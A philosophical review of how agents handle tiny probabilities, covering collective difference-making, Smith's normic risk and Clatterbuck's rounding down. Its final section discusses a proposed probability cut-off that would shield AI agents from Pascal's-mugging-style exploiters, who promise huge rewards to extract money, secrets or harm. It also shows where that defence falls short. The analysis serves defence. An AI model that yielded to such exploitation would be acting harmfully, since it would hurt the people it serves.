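Kosonen suggests a corresponding remedy for groups, Collective Difference-Making. An agent should take other people's choices into account and ask whether everyone's choices together can make a non-negligible difference. On one reading, everybody should choose a threshold low enough to prevent Each-We Dilemmas. For a defender to fire when the other 99,999 do, the threshold would have to be below about 1 in 3 million. If there were a million systems, each a tenth as likely to succeed, it would have to be ten times lower. On the other reading, people keep their threshold but apply it to the combined effect of all their choices, much as Smith and Monton do for one agent's repeated choices.

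Kosonen's figures for real asteroids show that whether thinking collectively matters depends on the threshold. A programme to find almost any undiscovered asteroid more than ten kilometres wide would cost at most $1.2 billion and lower the chance of human extinction in the next century by about 1 in 300 billion. A donation of $10,000 would lower it by only about 1 in 33 quadrillion. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion lies between the two, so a donor who uses it would ignore her own contribution but not the whole programme. With Buffon's threshold, even the whole programme is negligible, so thinking collectively makes no difference.

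A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, objects that someone who cares only about welfare should compare the options available to her, not those available to the group. A defender can fire one system or none. She can't make the others fire, so the chance that 100,000 shots would succeed doesn't apply to any option she has.

Kosonen mentions several possible answers:

- Groups may have reasons to act, just as individuals do. If the defenders together ought to stop the asteroid, each may have a reason to do her part.
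- An act may help to cause a result without making a difference to it. The philosopher Julia Nefsky defends this view for cases in which it is still open whether enough people will act. Kosonen isn't sure that Nefsky would apply it to the asteroid, where each shot has its own chance of success regardless of the others.
- Rule-consequentialists follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best results. A rule of firing at asteroids would presumably be one of them.
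- Evidential decision theory tells an agent to consider what her choice is evidence for, as well as what it causes. If the other defenders think as she does, her decision to fire is evidence that they will fire too.

The last answer requires only a little correlation. If her firing raised the probability that all the others fire from zero to about 1 in 20,000, the chance of success given that she fires would reach Buffon's threshold. *Summary* treats evidential theories as plausible but doubts that such correlations matter much unless one counts similar agents across a vast multiverse. That doubt seems too pessimistic for defenders with the same training and the same decision rule, though it may well be right for donors, who give for many different reasons.

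What the others will do also matters. Under one of Parfit's principles, the members of a group ought to act if together they would make the outcome better, but only if each believes that enough of the others will act. Defenders who expect nobody else to fire don't meet this condition, so the principle gives them no reason to start. Kosonen leaves open whether it is enough that many people face the same choice, or whether enough of them must also stop ignoring small chances. If facing the same choice is enough, the defenders would fire, but a lone defender might have to spend 10 on a shot whose chance of helping is still below her threshold.

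### Agents on other planets

The remedy has a cost even if one of these justifications works. It violates a principle called Separability. Let X and Y be prospects for the part of the world that an agent can affect, and Z a prospect for somewhere far away. Separability requires that

X is better than Y if and only if X together with Z is better than Y together with Z.

In other words, what happens in a distant galaxy shouldn't change which option is better here.

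Kosonen imagines that a different asteroid is heading for each of many planets, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are 100,000 planets and the chance is again 1 in 20,000. If every planet fires, the chance that at least one survives is 99.3 per cent. An agent on Earth who considers them all together should therefore fire, though she should do nothing if Earth were the only planet in danger. But the other planets don't change what she gives up by firing or her chance of saving Earth.

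The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose Pascal and five people on other planets each face a different mugger, and the threats are independent, with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion each. The total is above Monton's threshold, so Pascal should count his mugger's threat in full and pay. If muggers had approached only four of the others, he could have kept his wallet. (If all six faced the same mugger, and everything depended on whether he had magical powers, the total would remain negligible. Kosonen makes this point about a googolplex of agents.)

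Tail discounting also violates Separability, as in Barrett's choice between a charity and research, so the problem is not unique to thinking collectively. It still seems absurd that Pascal must know how many muggers there are in another galaxy before he can refuse the one in front of him.

### Who belongs to the group

A smaller group would limit the absurdity, but Kosonen notes that it would also bring back the dilemmas. If humans consider only people alive now, they may fall into an Each-We Dilemma with future generations. If they ignore the other planets, every planet may decide not to fire. But if they include everyone, there may be so many agents that the threshold hardly ever lets them ignore a small chance.

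Under Parfit's test, the group that together harms or benefits people is the smallest group for which the harm or benefit would not have occurred if all its members had acted differently. This sensibly excludes bystanders, such as Fred Astaire in his example, but it doesn't always pick out one group. If five people stand on a platform that needs only four to save some miners, any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by staying away. The test has a similar problem with the defenders, because any three of them are enough to raise the chance of success above Buffon's threshold.

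Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, aliens or AI systems would count as agents. Evidential decision theory fairly clearly implies that others count to the extent that they resemble the deciding agent. A view based on joint action would include only those who take part in the same project, so it would leave out aliens we will never meet.

Even with a clear definition, an agent may have no idea how many members the group has. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that countless others face the same kind of choice. Kosonen points out that ignoring this chance and taking it seriously each support themselves. If she ignores it, the group she considers is small, so she is right to ignore small chances. If she takes it seriously, the group may be enormous, so she is right to take small chances seriously. A mugger would encourage Pascal to take such a chance seriously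 by telling him that there are muggers everywhere, and Pascal would have no way to check.

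## Ignoring far-fetched or poorly supported threats instead of improbable ones

If a stranger told Pascal that there were muggers in every galaxy, Pascal would probably dismiss the story as far-fetched or for lack of evidence, without estimating its probability. According to two recent proposals, we should ignore threats for these reasons rather than because they are improbable.

### Normic risk

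In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a stranger who demands a wallet and claims he can order a nuclear strike. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, and the strike would kill several billion people, the expected number of deaths from refusing is several. Smith thinks it must still be rational to keep the wallet. But he doesn't think the low probability is enough to justify this, because some dangers that nobody should ignore are just as improbable.

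Smith compares a short drive to the pharmacy, to buy painkillers for a friend, with a "death lottery". In the lottery, someone puts one bullet in one of a huge number of revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive. So if a probability threshold lets the driver ignore the risk of a fatal accident, it also lets her ignore the risk of a death in the lottery. Smith finds this deeply objectionable. Most of us would make the drive to relieve a friend's headache, but we wouldn't run the lottery for that.

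On Smith's account, the drive and the lottery differ because a death on the drive would need a special explanation, such as the brakes failing or somebody running into the road. A death in the lottery would need none, since the bullet could just as easily have been in that chamber as in any other. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need such an explanation, given the agent's evidence. Being abnormal is different from being rare. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have delayed the bus, but a poker player who loses with three of a kind has just been unlucky. The more abnormal an outcome would be, the lower its normic risk.

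Smith turns this into a ranking. The most normal propositions have an abnormality of 0, the next most normal have 1, and so on. Writing ab(X) for the abnormality of X, he adopts three rules:

- ab(X) = 0 if X is bound to be true.
- ab(X) = ∞ if X is impossible.
- ab(X or Y) = ab(X) or ab(Y), whichever is lower.

The reason for the third rule is that explaining X also explains why "X or Y" is true. The abnormality of an outcome O given an action A is ab(O and A) − ab(A), the extra explanation O would need once the agent has chosen A.

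The agent then sets a threshold t, which is now a rank instead of a probability, and leaves out every outcome that is more abnormal than t. If ψ is the statement that none of those outcomes happens, the normic de minimis expected utility of an action is

NDEU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A and ψ) × u(O), summed over the possible outcomes O.

The agent uses abnormality to decide which outcomes to consider, then weights those outcomes by their probability. Suppose t is 1 and a nuclear strike ordered by the stranger has an abnormality of 3. The agent leaves out the strike, so it expects to lose a wallet if it pays and nothing if it refuses.

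Smith claims that this overcomes two obstacles, the lottery and the disjunction problem. In a lottery, some ticket has to come up, so "one of the tickets comes up" has an abnormality of 0. By the third rule, at least one ticket must then have an abnormality of 0, and since all the tickets are equally normal, they all do. The agent can't ignore any of them, however many there are. The disjunction problem arises for the house owner who may ignore each of two types of asbestos but not asbestos in general. If a danger is normal enough to count, the third rule guarantees that at least one part of it counts too, so nobody can divide it into parts that are all negligible. If the stranger drew his punishment from a thousand cards, it would make no difference to a normic agent, because each card is as normal as the threat itself.

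Extra detail can still change the agent's choice. Suppose a stranger threatens either to break a window or to summon a dragon. If the agent treats this as one outcome, it counts the dragon along with the window, but if it lists them separately, it can ignore the dragon. Smith proves, however, that for any decision there is a description detailed enough that adding more detail changes nothing.

### When somebody is almost certain to act

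Smith himself raises a much less welcome consequence of the third rule. After an earthquake, 20 supports are holding up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any one failure would be both improbable and abnormal. If each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, there is about an 18 per cent chance of a collapse. But a collapse only requires one support to fail, so it is no less abnormal than a single failure, and somebody thinking of moving in could therefore ignore that risk. Smith notes that they could choose a stricter threshold, but that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason, and he leaves the problem open.

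The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose a security office receives letters that each demand 10 and threaten a loss of 1,000,000. It investigates and clears every writer, finding that each has no weapon, no criminal record and a job in another country. A cleared writer could carry out the threat only if the investigation had gone badly wrong. The office gives that an abnormality of 2, and its threshold is 1. It estimates that each cleared writer has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying out the threat if it refuses to pay.

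| Letters | Chance that at least one writer acts | Abnormality of this | Buffon's threshold applied to the total | Normic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 3 | About 1 in 6,667 | 2 | Count | Ignore |
| 13,863 | 50% | 2 | Count | Ignore |
| 184,200 | 99.99% | 2 | Count | Ignore |

With 184,200 letters, paying everyone would cost about 1.8 million and refusing everyone would lose about 9.2 million on average, yet the normic office values refusal at zero. An agent that compares each letter's probability with a threshold also refuses everyone, but it can correct the mistake by adding up the risks. The normic office gains nothing by considering the letters together, because "at least one sender acts" is never more normal than the most normal individual threat.

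With 184,200 writers, it is hard to accept that an attack by at least one of them is still abnormal. If they all did nothing, that would seem to be what needed explaining. But Smith's ranking implies that it needs no explanation. Either somebody attacks or nobody does, so one of these must have an abnormality of 0, and it must be the second because the office has already given the first an abnormality of 2. Smith could reply that any particular attack would still need its own explanation, and that he never equated the abnormal with the infrequent. The reply is consistent, but the office has to decide about all the letters, and for that decision the expected number of attacks matters far more than how surprising each would be.

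One remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is both abnormal and improbable. Smith argues that this achieves nothing, since one can always divide the roof's collapse into more specific outcomes until each is improbable enough to ignore. He is right if the agent checks each outcome's probability separately, but it could instead ignore abnormal outcomes only while their combined probability stays below, say, 1 in 10,000. The office could then ignore two letters but not three, while Pascal could still ignore far more muggers than he will ever meet. If the combined probability exceeded the limit, the agent would still need a rule for choosing which abnormal outcomes to count, and tail discounting is one candidate.

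Smith narrows the problem in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* by pointing out that knowing something seldom happens doesn't by itself make it abnormal. If the office had investigated nobody and knew only that 1 in 20,000 such writers acts, an attack would need no special explanation. The office would have to count every letter in full, and would pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 50. So a normic agent deals sensibly with a crowd of unexamined strangers but goes wrong with those it has checked, even if the remaining risk is the same.

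A rival who wants to cause harm can exploit an agent that ignores far-fetched threats by choosing an outlandish method. An unsigned draft, *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, compares two equally probable risks, one of which would be worse and more abnormal, and objects that the worse one is the smaller risk on the normic account. Someone who wants money needs the agent to take the threat seriously, so he should make the harm depend on a lottery. If a stranger really did command nuclear weapons, he could threaten to launch them only if a particular ticket won a billion-ticket lottery, and the agent would have to count the threat.

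### Three objections and Smith's replies

The first of Lundgren and Stefánsson's three objections to normic risk was that it violates statewise dominance, as it does with the two playground paints if the child's condition is abnormal enough to ignore. Smith says he could either accept the violation or use ordinary expected utility to break ties. He admits that breaking ties takes more calculation, but says that ties are unusual and that saving effort was never his main reason for ignoring small risks.

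The second objection is that some abnormal dangers are easy to deal with and shouldn't be ignored. For example, a doctor shouldn't ignore diabetes or Addison's disease, which are abnormal but have effective treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient with symptoms didn't have the disease, the symptoms would need some other explanation, so the disease may not be abnormal for that patient. Lundgren and Stefánsson had anticipated this reply and pointed to Lyme disease, which may have no identifiable symptoms early on. Smith imagines booking a trip abroad when he has no fever or rash and no reason to think a tick has bitten him. He might have Lyme disease and be too ill to travel, but he thinks this is the kind of possibility he may ignore.

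That seems right for one traveller. It is less convincing for a health ministry deciding whether to offer a cheap test to a million people in the same position. If on average 1 in 10,000 of them is infected, there will be about 100 cases. But if each person's infection would be too abnormal to count, the third rule lets the ministry ignore the possibility that anyone is infected.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's last objection is that the worst dangers are sometimes the most abnormal. Building materials can release radon, a radioactive gas. The amount is usually tiny, and a very high level would be both more abnormal and more harmful. Smith replies that average levels are only statistics, and that a high level would need a special explanation only if someone had tested the materials and found them safe. But he agrees that his theory lets agents ignore some extreme possibilities, and thinks it should.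 Suppose the route to the closer and cheaper of two shops passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving there slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting urgent negotiations and indirectly starting a nuclear war. Smith thinks it would be absurd to choose where to buy groceries on that basis.

Smith also emphasises that nobody has to ignore abnormal risks. An agent may rationally choose either the option with the highest normic expected utility or the one with the highest ordinary expected utility, so the security office may pay all the letter writers. This makes the theory less alarming, but it also makes a money pump possible. On Monday an insurer offers to cover one letter for 40. The cover is worth 50 by ordinary expected utility, so the office may buy it. On Tuesday the insurer offers to buy the policy back for 1. The policy is worth nothing by normic expected utility,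 so the office may sell it. After two permissible choices, the office has lost 39 and again has no cover. It could avoid this by always using the same procedure, but Smith's theory doesn't require that.

Smith later uses the normic definition in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) to develop a theory on which no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death. The theory still allows somebody to drive to the pharmacy to relieve one headache, even though driving carries a small risk of death.

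### Rounding down for lack of evidence

The other proposal keeps probabilities but takes into account how well we know them. Hayley Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes known chances from uncertainty about what the world is like. In the St. Petersburg game, we know that the coin is fair and can work out the chance of a hundred tails in a row. In Pascal's mugging, we might say there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, but no model gives us that number, and it only expresses how unsure we are. Clatterbuck defends ignoring small probabilities that express this kind of uncertainty, and leaves open whether an agent should ever ignore a small known chance.

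She explains this by comparing evidence with a measuring instrument. If all our rulers are marked in centimetres, we may be sure that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide but unable to tell 10.4 from 10.6. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10 per cent chance of rain from a 30 per cent chance, but not 11 per cent from 12. An agent whose evidence is this coarse may treat a probability of 0.50001 as 0.5, and for the same reason it may treat 0.00001 as zero.

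Monton calls such tiny probabilities "amorphous", and Clatterbuck uses a second mugger to show why they are a poor basis for decisions. Suppose a mugger offers Pascal a billion dollars tomorrow for a wallet containing one dollar, and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger will pay. Another mugger may be round the corner who will offer two billion, but only if Pascal still has his wallet. Pascal should refuse the first mugger if the chance of that is above 1 in 2 billion and accept if it is below, but no evidence he could have would settle which it is.

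Pascal's credence might then be a range, such as from 0 to 1 in 900 million, instead of a single number. Clatterbuck takes from the philosopher Sarah Moss the view that an agent may act on any credence within its range and may choose one for practical reasons. Pascal may therefore act on a credence of zero without believing that the mugger's story is impossible.

Clatterbuck lists four objections to ordinary probability thresholds and argues that her version does better on each:

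- **The threshold is arbitrary.** Here the quality of the evidence sets it. She concedes that some arbitrariness remains, because an agent must still decide how uncertain it has to be before it rounds down.
- **The principles of rational choice suddenly change at the threshold.** On her view they stay the same throughout, but below a certain point the agent can no longer tell what they recommend.
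- **The agent can't compare options below the threshold.** It ought to prefer a free missile launcher with a 1 in 1 billion chance of stopping an asteroid to one with a 1 in 2 billion chance. If its evidence really can't tell them apart, treating them alike is correct. If it can, the agent may stop rounding down for that decision.
- **The agent ignores important outcomes.** She finds this the hardest to answer.

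Suppose a missile would stop an asteroid with a probability somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million, and its cost and benefit are known. Buying it might be clearly worthwhile, and rounding the probability down to zero seems reckless. Clatterbuck thinks this kind of case casts the most doubt on rounding down. Her best answer is that the agent has practical reasons to act on a higher credence, because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth. Rounding down becomes more reasonable when buying the missile creates comparable dangers, such as a terrorist stealing it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

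How the agent treats a mugger then depends on what else the agent thinks of. If Pascal considers only the mugger's threat, losing a wallet is also much less serious than the harm he might suffer by refusing, so he has the same reason to act on a higher credence. He avoids this only if he remembers that paying might have equally terrible consequences.

### Whether the total is also unresolvable

Suppose the security office can't give a precise probability for any letter, only that each writer's chance of acting is between zero and 1 in 20,000. If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one attack from 13,863 letters is then between zero and 50 per cent. The office is still very uncertain, but its uncertainty no longer concerns a tiny probability. Because the range includes zero, Moss's view permits the office to act as if the chance were zero. Clatterbuck's precautionary reasoning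 instead favours paying everyone, since that would cost much less than a single attack.

The total may even be easier to estimate than its parts. Suppose police records show that about five in every 100,000 such letters lead to an attack. The office may have no idea which writers are dangerous, and its evidence about any one of them may be compatible with zero. But if it receives 100,000 letters and attacks occur independently, there is only about a 0.7 per cent chance that none will follow. Zero is no longer a reasonable estimate of the total, and Clatterbuck acknowledges in a note that her defence may fail when zero lies outside the agent's range. The office can't consistently round every letter down to zero if it knows that together they are very dangerous. (She also worries about the opposite problem. If an agent always takes seriously some model on which an outcome is impossible, zero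 will always be in its range, and it may always round down.)

Experience can improve the evidence, but not very quickly. Suppose the office has refused a million similar letters without harm. If the chance of an attack were 3 in a million per letter, the chance of seeing no attacks would have been only about 5 per cent, so the true figure is probably lower. But at 3 in a million, the chance of at least one attack from the next million letters would be 95 per cent. To be confident that the total risk stays below Buffon's threshold, the office could ignore only about 33 more letters.

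Rounding down poorly supported threats also gives both the agent and its rivals a reason to keep the agent ignorant. A rival who wants the harm to happen has a reason to reveal as little as possible, since the agent will ignore any threat whose probability it can't estimate. The agent has a reason not to investigate a threat if it would rather not have to act on what it finds. Looking at many threats together reduces both problems, because the rival would then have to hide how often such threats succeed as well as his own plans.

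### A cut-off for AI agents

*Bounding the Long Tail* proposes a probability cut-off for AI agents. Vipul Razdan posted it as a preprint on 7 January 2026, and the preprint server now links to a published version in the engineering library IEEE Xplore. The proposal is theoretical, and Razdan leaves experiments to future work.

He is concerned with exploiters who might use the mugger's method on an AI system. A system that maximised expected utility might hand over money, disclose secrets or hurt somebody in return for the promise of an enormous reward that the exploiter never has to deliver.

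Razdan adopts a threshold rule from Nicholas Smith, in which the cut-off, ε, can vary with the agent and the situation. He adds a way to set its minimum. An AI system always has some chance of being badly mistaken about its situation, because of a hardware fault, corrupted software or successful deception. Razdan suggests that this chance might be 10^-10 or less in a well-designed system. He argues that if a hypothesis is less probable than such a failure, the failure better explains any apparent evidence for it, so the agent may disregard the hypothesis. A group of independent agents could use a lower cut-off, because a majority failing at once is less likely than a single agent failing.

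Razdan claims that truncating probabilities makes these gambles "unexploitable". This is too strong even for a single offer, because an exploiter who can raise the probability of his promise just above ε can still name an arbitrarily large reward. Limits on utility, which Razdan recommends as an optional extra protection, would help here. The abstract also says that the framework preserves dominance, but simply discarding outcomes doesn't preserve it, as naive discounting shows.

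The argument also doesn't cover many threats at once. Razdan mentions one aggregation problem, which he attributes to the economist Kenneth Arrow, that many improbable outcomes might together account for all the probability. He deals with it by requiring that ε be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. This prevents the agent from discarding every outcome, but it doesn't limit the total risk the agent discards over a series of decisions.

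Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below ε = 10^-10, and each threat has an independent probability of 5 × 10^-11 of leading to harm. The agent ignores every threat, and after about 14 billion of them there is an even chance that at least one harm has occurred. A person would take far longer than a lifetime to receive that many threats. But a million copies of an AI system, each receiving one automated threat a minute, would receive them in less than ten days.

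Razdan's own reason for the cut-off also stops applying long before then. With only three such threats, the probability that at least one is genuine is about 1.5 × 10^-10, which is higher than the chance that the agent's reasoning has failed. By his standard, the agent may ignore each threat individually, but not the possibility that at least one is real. He leaves improbable threats that arise over long periods for future work.
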